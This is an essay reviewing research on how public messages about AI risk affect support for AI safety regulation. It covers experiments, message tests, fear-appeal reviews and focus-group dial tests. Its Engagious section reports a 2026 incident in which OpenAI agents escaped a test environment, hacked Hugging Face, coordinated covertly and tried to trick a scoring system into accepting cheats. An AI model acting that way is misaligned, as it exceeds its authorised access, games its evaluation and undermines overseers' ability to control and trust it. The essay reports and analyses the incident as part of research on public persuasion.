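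The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, overstates the findings for campaigns that stress AI's dangers. The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered the share of people willing to sign any petition by 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points respectively, but the pessimistic speech had no significant effect. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech made signing the pessimistic petition 7.7 points more likely, but this was one of many subgroups the researchers examined, so the result needs a separate test.

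Their explanation may also be out of date. The invented politician had no party, so the speeches gave voters no party cue, or signal of where their own side stands. Two years later, the 2026 polls on whether AI is moving too fast or needs more regulation show gaps of 13 to 25 points between Democrats and Republicans. Voters who moderate their views after a speech by a politician with no party might not do so after hearing a president from their own party attack regulation.

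### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people directly whether a message changed their views. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson argues for a mass movement on AI safety and reports a pilot study of 100 Americans. He recruited 20 from his friends and family and paid the other 80 through the survey site Prolific. Each person read one of four texts about AI risk. One explained superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with an analogy about an eight-year-old who has to put adults in charge of a company. Of its 25 readers, 56% said it had made them moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation, and another 20% said slightly more.

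The 56% amounts to 14 people, perhaps including some of Wilson's friends and relatives. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the confidence interval would run from about 37% to 75%. The main problem, though, is that people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and a larger sample would not fix that.

People who already supported regulation may answer "more supportive" because that option comes closest to expressing their support. Others may see that the author hopes to persuade them and answer politely, particularly if they know him. Wilson's answer options also made it easier to report increased support, since they included three degrees of "more supportive" and only one of "less supportive".

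A control group would show how much of the 56% comes from these habits. Suppose a second group had read a neutral article about how chatbots work, and 40% of them also said they had become moderately or much more supportive. Only the remaining 16 points could then be attributed to the warning. Wilson's other three texts can't serve as controls because they were also warnings. He found no statistically significant differences among the four. His conclusion that a three-minute text can readily influence opinion might be right, but establishing it would take a survey experiment with a neutral control text.

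Asking the same questions before and after a message is an improvement because respondents don't have to remember or judge how their views changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes such a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. But people who attend a talk about AI risk have chosen the subject, and those who see the questions a second time may guess what the organisers hope to find. A comparison group from the same audience that heard a different talk would help with the guessing, but the audience would still be self-selected.

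### The size of the effect

The two experiments with a control group and a question about government action found effects of similar size when measured in standard deviations. Battiston and colleagues found a 6.7-point effect on a yes-or-no question with 64% support. The standard deviation for such a question is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, so the effect is about 0.14 standard deviations. In the mock-article experiment, the p-value and group sizes imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the effect on support for regulation is about 0.12 standard deviations. Both effects are well below the averages of 0.35 to 0.42 reported for source credibility, although those averages cover attitudes on many subjects.

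A single warning might raise support for government action from 64% to about 71% among people who have just read it, but Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect about two months later. The optimistic speech reduced support, so the gap between the two messages was slightly larger than the effect of the warning alone. People who read the pessimistic speech were 9.3 percentage points more likely to want intervention than people who read the optimistic one.

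The direction of the effect is more certain than its size for any particular safety law. Neither experiment asked about mandatory testing, incident reports or an off switch, and both focused mainly on jobs and other everyday harms. Both also date from 2024, and people who have since followed two years of AI news may have firmer views and be less swayed by a single article or speech.

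## Which dangers persuade people, extinction or everyday harms?

Most of the experiments described so far used warnings about jobs and other everyday harms. Many campaigners for AI safety rules are more afraid that AI more capable than people will escape human control and kill everyone. Extinction came last in the two main tests that compared it with everyday harms as a campaign message. But those tests measured how compelling people found the messages and how willing they were to act, so it is still unclear whether talking about jobs or children wins more support for a safety law than talking about extinction.

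### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument against extinction messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. All four take the risk of extinction seriously, but they think talking about it won't build a movement large enough to win regulation. They give three psychological reasons.

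One possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which studies how people cope with knowing they will die, reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or hold more tightly to their existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that this happens with messages about AI, and some of their own material counts against it. Their best example of a story that moved the public is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot, and that story also reminds people of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction do too, yet they did moderately well in the test.

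They also suggest that people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The Harvard talk mentioned earlier was about the book of that title by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. These people had chosen to attend, so the result only shows that a blunt message doesn't necessarily put off an interested audience.

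The next reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months will be eight times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three. Someone who expects it to grow each year by as much as it did in the first would predict 22 times after three years. A warning about what AI could do in a few years may therefore sound far-fetched. But the same mistake would make people underestimate how soon AI could do their jobs, so it can't explain why a message about jobs would do better than one about extinction.

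The last reason is that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Almost everyone has needed a job or been a teenager, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Of the three reasons, this one best fits the test results because it distinguishes extinction from everyday harms.

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for these arguments. Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success in changing opinion and policy, although nobody had lived through a full nuclear war either. They answer in a footnote that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may explain why the film felt real, but not why viewers weren't put off by the reminder of their own deaths.

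The exception also weakens the conclusion. If people can be moved by a catastrophe once they have something to compare it with, extinction messages may only lack familiar examples, and new examples can appear. A recent one is the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. The most successful story in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) starts with current harms, moves to this incident, and ends with catastrophe.

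### Searches and a viral warning

Trippenbach and colleagues also compare Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were rare and peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news of three deaths linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered Raine's death.

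The researchers acknowledge that search data are a limited guide to how much an issue matters to people. Someone can want stricter rules without searching for "AI regulation", and a burst of news can raise searches for a week without persuading anyone to support regulation.

The claim that extinction gets little attention is also out of date. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the warning was more likely to create anxiety than change, because it gave the public and regulators nothing specific to act on. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll the following month, the share of people who thought AI could threaten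 humankind was no higher than in August 2025. The warning may have strengthened existing fears, but the poll shows no sign that it spread them to more people.

### The Seismic MaxDiff test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from five online panels. They set demographic quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. The study's stated aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

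Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times:

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543

The simplest way to score a message is:

Score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people chose a message about jobs as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times. Its score would be (1,240 − 530) / 3,543 = 0.20. A message they chose as best 600 times and as worst 1,100 times would score −0.14. Scores range from −1, for a message people always choose as worst, to 1, for one they always choose as best. A score of zero means people chose the message equally often as best and worst.

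Messages about jobs were the most persuasive on average. Messages about children also did well and varied the least from one another, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results are less uniform. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, while messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 65 and over were the most receptive to messages about children and jobs.

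Each message was shown so many times that the sampling error in its score is small. For a message chosen as best a quarter of the time and as worst a quarter of the time, the margin of error would be about 0.02, or somewhat more because the same people answered repeatedly. A bigger weakness is that only three sentences represent each theme. The mental health theme had a negative average only because one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so badly. Without it, the average was zero. Different sentences about extinction might also have scored differently.

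### Why a ranking doesn't measure persuasion

Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the messages' scores average zero, and some must be negative even if every message is persuasive. For example, a message about jobs might raise support for mandatory testing by 6 points and a message about extinction by 5. The extinction message could still come last if most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling.

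A message's score also depends on the other messages in the test. Adding three weak messages would raise the scores of the other 18, because people would have something worse to reject. As with any MaxDiff test, the winning theme may not have changed anyone's opinion, because people may have picked the danger they already worried about.

Someone could choose the jobs message, the top result, in every question and still never contact a legislator. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position.

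### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, more directly tested people's willingness to act. It has an interest in the subject, having already offered in *Waging Nonviolence* (2025) to help a future AI safety movement with its research. Its funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed experiments with eight groups in both Britain and the United States.

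The British trial surveyed 3,467 adults in March 2026. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes it as randomised and registered in advance. People read about different AI harms, and the Lab combined measures of their willingness to act into an index. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation during the study.

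This is better evidence than a ranking of messages, but the index is easy to misread. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab rescaled the results. Extinction's score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that extinction was one-seventh as effective as the environment. The petition figure combines all participants, so it can't show which harm led people to sign.

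The groups may also have been too small to separate themes on signing alone. If the Lab kept its planned eight groups, each had about 433 people. With a quarter of each group signing, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 433) ≈ 0.058, or about 6 points

The two tests had similar results for extinction but differed on which message worked best. Jobs came top in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. Seismic didn't test environmental messages, so one might have beaten jobs in its test. The countries and the measures also differ, and worry is a poor guide to which harm makes people act. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 69% of British workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, yet jobs had only a middling score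 in the Lab's trial.

The forum post supports the trial with a comparison from real life. About 300 people joined a February 2026 march in London organised by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one Pennsylvania data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures. But marching takes much more effort than signing, and the two happened in different countries. PauseAI UK also says that half of the marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group focused on existing harms, so the march didn't test the extinction message alone.

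### Fear without priority

A lack of public concern about losing control of AI doesn't explain why extinction messages fail. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves say polls have consistently found about 60% of people concerned, in line with the Reuters/Ipsos poll. However, the forum post says Seismic's research found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both accounts draw on Seismic's work, and they are hard to reconcile unless they rely on different survey questions.

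In a poll before the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, Public First found that 48% of the public agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 12% disagreed. In another 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed.

Seismic's own survey shows that people can have such concerns without making AI a priority. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Overall, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But when respondents ranked important problems, they put the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

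Concern about jobs and relationships was about as widespread as concern about loss of control in other polls, so the advantage of everyday harms may come from their links to problems that people already rank highly. Someone who thinks unemployment is a leading national problem can see AI as one of its causes without deciding that AI is itself a leading issue. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that the public sees AI as part of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure.

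They also used the survey to look for people who would be easier to mobilise. They sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions and highlighted two, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". The first are keen users of AI who worry about their own jobs, and the second worry more about society. Among World Guardians, 60% said there was too little regulation, the highest share of any group. But the researchers chose these groups partly because their members were already politically active and concerned about AI, and the survey didn't test whether a message made them more so.

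### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement called for reducing extinction risk to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". To learn why some people disagreed, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 31.2% who disagreed into categories. A comment could fit more than one category.

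| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others accepted that AI needed careful monitoring but didn't think it would wipe out humanity. The statement contains claims about danger and priorities, and someone can reject either claim and still want AI companies to test their systems.

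This suggests changes that campaigners could test, such as leaving out nuclear war or explaining why rules have to come before the danger does. Either change may not work, since answering an objection doesn't always change someone's mind. The comments date from 2023, when one person dismissed the threat because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Fewer people may find that argument convincing after three more years of progress.

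### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction messages often say that these messages distract from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American, recruited through Prolific in samples balanced by gender and ideology. One group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks, another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar.

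Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is further evidence that people don't simply shut out such warnings. People in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The effects on concern about immediate harms were inconsistent. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a little more cautious than their title. They don't report whether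 the headlines changed support for regulation.

Their experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction draws money or officials' attention away from present harms, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that AI companies promoted the subject, and that politicians probably found it more relatable than statistical bias. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That makes a large diversion less likely, though present harms might have received still more attention without such talk.

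### Should campaigners say what they fear most?

Some campaigners think the public needs to hear about extinction directly. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that much of the public gets its information from online creators. On this view, extinction messages tested poorly partly because few people have heard the argument properly, and repeating it could improve the results. The Harvard survey, in which newcomers to the issue changed their opinions most, gives this view limited support.

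Campaigners also have a practical reason to be candid. If parents support regulation because chatbots have harmed teenagers, an age limit may satisfy them. Those harms don't explain why a company should test whether its systems can escape human control, or why anyone should accept the drawbacks of delaying those systems. Campaigners who want such rules will have to mention the danger at some point, and they may look evasive if they have avoided it until then.

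Trippenbach and colleagues reply that laws passed because of everyday harms can also reduce catastrophic ones. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. They admit the anger could instead lead only to age restrictions and symbolic bans.

Examples in the forum post show that everyday harms can lead to either narrow or broad measures. California passed a law on companion chatbots, and the chatbot company Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, but neither step deals with loss of control. In Britain, the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content that harmed her and now extends to AI chatbots. But the act wouldn't necessarily require a company to check whether its system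 could help someone build a biological weapon.

Part of the disagreement is about whom to persuade. According to the forum post, ControlAI's team of three used the extinction argument to win public backing for AI safety measures from more than a hundred British parliamentarians. The post concludes that this argument can work in private meetings with politicians but is the wrong way to build public pressure. That is plausible, but ControlAI had no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard about jobs instead. Voters can also read what campaigners tell politicians, and may wonder why they heard a different argument.

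### The charge of testing for alarm

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng criticises organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large test by an unnamed British group, very probably the Social Change Lab trial, in which messages about extinction largely failed while those about warfare and the environment did better. He expects a flood of messages on those two subjects and fears that they will produce bad laws, as he believes exaggerated fear of nuclear power did. According to a summary in Ben's Bites, the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had earlier made a similar charge, that safety groups tested stories to see which best convinced people that AI would cause human extinction.

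The best reply is that testing only shows a campaign which claims to emphasise, and doesn't make a true claim false. A group that worries about both child safety and extinction isn't lying when it talks to parents about children. Ng himself says that harm to children, job losses and AI-enabled warfare deserve serious attention. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, including their hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules against catastrophic ones. Some campaigners have also kept warning about extinction even though it tests badly, which suggests they don't just say whatever works.

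The reply doesn't cover a group that adopts a cause only because it scored well. Environmental harm scored highest in the British trial, but Ng argues that the public already thinks data centres are worse for the environment than they are. A safety group that has never studied data centres' water or energy use would deserve his criticism if it campaigned on the issue because of that result. It would also have trouble explaining how the rule it wants, such as testing AI models before release, would reduce that use.

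## Should a message open with the danger or with the remedy?

A solution-first message opens with a specific remedy, such as testing AI systems before release, and describes the danger later. There is some evidence on which remedies to offer and how to describe them, but hardly any on whether they should come first.

According to the theory of solution aversion, people doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy proposed for it. Research on fear appeals, which try to persuade by describing a threat, suggests that a warning works better when it also gives people something effective to do.

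### Disliked remedies

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that Republicans doubt climate science partly because they dislike the best-known remedies for climate change. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their main experiment. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, such as new green technology, 55% did. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

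Liberals reacted similarly when the subject was crime. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The 33-point gap among Republicans is very uncertain, because the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Suppose that the climate experiment had 188, that half were Republicans, and that the researchers divided them equally between the two policies. Each group would then have had 47 Republicans, and the margin of error on the gap would be:

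1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 47 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 47) ≈ 0.185, or about 19 points

The true gap could therefore be as small as 14 points or as large as 52. An effect near 33 points would also be much larger than later research has found. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Campbell and Kay, tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Solution aversion predicts that a targeted message will work much better on one group than another, but the effects varied little by party. The researchers consider this inconsistent with theories that make that kind of prediction.

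The theory predicts that Republicans will doubt AI's dangers more if the proposed remedy is a new federal agency than if it is private testing or the right to sue. Liberals might doubt the dangers if the proposed remedy were to let American companies race ahead of China. None of the AI experiments described so far tested either prediction. The effect may be weaker than for climate change, because Republicans object less to regulating AI than to regulating business in general.

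### Fear and effective remedies

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of fear appeals, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the message recommended by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The average was 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can carry it out, and 0.21 for messages without one.

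A warning with no remedy was therefore about half as effective, but it still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports a contrary claim by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, that frightening messages backfire unless they include a solution. Their first experiment had 97 students. In the 21 samples that allowed Tannenbaum and colleagues to compare them, highly frightening messages weren't clearly more or less effective than moderately frightening ones, although the confidence interval was wide (−0.34 to 0.24).

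Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that one reason extinction messages do badly is that people shut out reminders of death. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' results, messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16 when measured on the same day, compared with 0.34 for other messages. They don't count this as a real difference because the confidence intervals overlap, though only slightly. Studies with later measurements showed no consistent pattern. Mentioning death may weaken a message, but the average same-day effect of messages that did so was still positive.

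Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, reviewed 84 manuscripts to find which kind of assurance helps. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they told people that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no clear difference, but only one manuscript had varied that assurance on its own.

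These averages compare different studies, so other features of the messages may explain part of the gap. The review also includes 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the assurance within a single experiment. Frightening messages with the assurance beat frightening messages without it by 0.79 standard deviations. This effect is very large, but the comparisons averaged only 114 people each, and some of the comparison messages told people that the remedy was useless.

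About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review were about health, where people can usually protect themselves. Someone frightened of lung cancer can stop smoking, but a voter frightened of AI can't test a model herself. She has to believe both that mandatory testing would catch a dangerous system and that calling her senator would help make testing mandatory. On environmental and social topics, fear appeals had an average effect of only 0.06. The effects on support for regulation in the AI experiments, 0.12 and 0.14, are closer to that than to the averages for health.

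Campaigners can apply this research by explaining how a rule would prevent the harm. For example, a message could say that testing a model before release would show whether it can help someone build a biological weapon, in time for the company to withhold the model. A researcher could easily test whether that sentence increases support by showing one group the warning with the sentence and another group the warning alone.

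### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious used dial tests to develop a complete argument for AI rules. It ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August 2026.

In the first round, participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about an AI catastrophe. The script was less successful at making catastrophe plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

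Between the rounds, more details emerged about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face over several days in July, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that the agents, about 1,200 of them, had found a way to cheat on a hacking test and were trying to trick its scoring system into accepting the cheats.

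For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future catastrophe as scaremongering. Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, but in both rounds they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

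Engagious recommends this sequence for both sexes and both ideologies:

1. Start with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Describe the Hugging Face break-in as a real case of AI escaping its test environment, hacking others and deceiving people.
3. Move on to future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humanity.
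4. Finish with specific rules, which are necessary because the leading companies don't take safety seriously.

The rules are the six measures from the first round. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, and the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing. Citizens would have more say over data centres. Poll results on data centres vary widely depending on the alternative offered.

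The idea is to earn people's trust on problems they already recognise before asking them to believe in less familiar ones. Before it held any focus groups, Engagious expected this order to work, but it hadn't expected to need a real example to connect the present to the future.

Research on fear appeals suggests why such an example might help. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish severity (how bad the outcome would be) from susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to the audience). Messages that stressed both had an average effect of 0.39, versus 0.23 for those that stressed only severity, although the confidence intervals overlap. Extinction is already as severe as an outcome can be, so a warning about it can improve only by making it seem more likely. An account of something that has already happened may do that better than a prediction from a chief executive.

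### What the dial tests can't show

The break-in may not explain the second round's success. Engagious didn't assign people at random to hear one script or the other, and it changed several things at once. It dropped three executives whom conservatives hadn't found convincing, which might have helped even if nothing had replaced them. It also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Finally, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The earlier claim had done poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber.

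The size of the improvement is also unknown. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, the dial scores or the name of its client, and focus groups are so small that a difference of a few people could look like a large effect.

People found catastrophe more plausible, but Engagious doesn't report that support for the six measures also rose. First-round participants had backed those measures without worrying about catastrophe, so steps 2 and 3 may add little support for them. The steps could matter more for a stricter rule, such as a pause, or for making people rank AI higher among their concerns, but Engagious reports no results on either.

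Engagious also tested an opposing, "techno-optimistic" script, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food production and economic growth. But the firm itself calls that script's arguments weak, so this was an easy test for the safety script. A stronger opposing script would include the argument, made by some conservative men, that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement, which isn't among the six measures.

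News of the break-in doesn't seem to have had the same effect on the country as a whole, since the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll found fear of AI no more common than a year earlier. Perhaps few people had followed the story, or perhaps it is persuasive only when someone explains what it means. Participants may also have been shocked briefly and then forgotten about it.

Campaigners who use the story need to tell it accurately. Wijk and colleagues published their report on 26 August, after the last focus group, so participants heard an account written without it. An opponent could use Greenblatt's summary to say that the agents were cheating on a test, not attacking humanity. A campaign would do better to mention the cheating itself, because the worry is that the agents broke into another company's systems for the sake of a test score.

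### Does the order matter?

None of these studies tested the same message in both orders, with the danger first and with the remedy first. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested 16 hypotheses about fear appeals, and none was about order. Engagious describes no script that opened with the rules, so its sequence might be the best one or merely good enough. The AI experiments in earlier sections didn't compare the two orders either.

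The main argument for opening with the danger is that a rule can seem pointless until people know what it is for. This order also matches several theories of fear appeals, in which people first feel vulnerable and then ask whether the recommended action would protect them. However, Engagious's participants supported specific measures without accepting the catastrophic risks. A campaign that opens with those measures starts from something people already agree on, and anyone who stops reading after the first sentence has at least learned what the campaign proposes.

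Campbell and Kay's participants read about rising temperatures before they saw the policy, and the policy still affected how many Republicans believed the forecast. If that result is sound, a campaign can't avoid solution aversion by getting people to accept the danger before they hear about a remedy they dislike. It would have to offer a different remedy or describe the same one in terms its audience finds less objectionable.

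An experiment on order would be simple to design but would need many participants. Researchers could give two groups the same sentences in opposite orders, then ask both groups about the danger and the rule. If the order changed support for the rule by 2 percentage points, they would need roughly 9,000 people in each group to detect the change.

The researchers should also let participants stop reading whenever they like. Experiments often make people read the whole message, but outside a survey many people will see only the opening, and the order is likely to matter most for them.

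## Do labels such as "doomer", "longtermism" or "ban" cost support?

Campaigners for AI safety rules choose names for their cause and the measures they want, and their opponents will supply others. A movement's name, such as "longtermism", mainly affects what people think of its members and ideas. A policy's name, such as "ban", also describes what the law would do. If a "ban" polls worse than "standards", people may dislike the word or the stricter policy.

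### Names for movements and causes

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has long been linked to AI safety. Some of its members are longtermists, who believe that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Members have often argued about whether to promote these ideas by name or talk only about particular risks. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies on the question. Donors on the funding site Manifund paid for them, with more money from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with the movement.

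In the first study, about 1,400 American adults read one-sentence descriptions of eight causes and rated how much they liked a movement that promoted giving resources to each one. Each person saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause, chosen at random, so about 700 people rated each description. The moderate description of AI risk was about ensuring that advanced AI is safe "through research and regulation". The more controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

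People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there was none for climate change or pandemics. Rethink Priorities doesn't put AI risk in either group. The controversial pandemic description warned of "the destruction of humanity", so such language evidently doesn't always put people off, although memories of Covid-19 may have made it sound less alarmist. For AI, the study can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction", because the moderate description also offered a remedy and the controversial one didn't.

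The second study randomly assigned about 2,100 Americans to rate names alone, descriptions alone, or both together. Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave neutral answers when they saw only the name. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three forms, while "existential security" did poorly as a name.

"Longtermism" did particularly badly as a name, but the idea also did badly when people read the description without the name, so a new name alone would probably not win it support. This may be partly because the description mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" and no specific danger, whereas the description of global catastrophic risk reduction mentioned pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids.

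In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated each idea's name and description together on a scale from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). Rethink Priorities also estimated how likely a person was to rate AI safety above each of the other ideas.

| Idea | Average rating | Chance of rating AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | about 51% |
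| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | about 78% |

Pandemic preparedness scored close to the top two, and effective altruism and climate change action scored close to effective giving. Longtermism came last by a wide margin, but its average was still above the scale's midpoint of 4. People were also most interested in learning more about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety, and least interested in longtermism.

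AI risk ranked in the bottom half of ten causes for importance in Rethink Priorities' 2024 *Pulse* survey of 4,890 Americans, while cancer research and mental health ranked highest. The contrast with AI safety's high rank could be due to the other causes listed, the country surveyed or the use of "risk" instead of "safety". Democrats and Republicans differed little on AI risk but widely on climate change.

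### What the pilots can't show

Rethink Priorities warns against relying heavily on these results before larger studies repeat them with more descriptions. A longtermist argument with different wording might do well. The samples were also large enough to detect only fairly large differences. If ratings in the first study had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumed figure), the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting would be:

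2.8 × 1.5 × √(2 / 700) ≈ 0.22 points, or 0.15 standard deviations

In earlier experiments, warnings about AI changed support for regulation by slightly less than that. The pilots could easily have missed differences that small.

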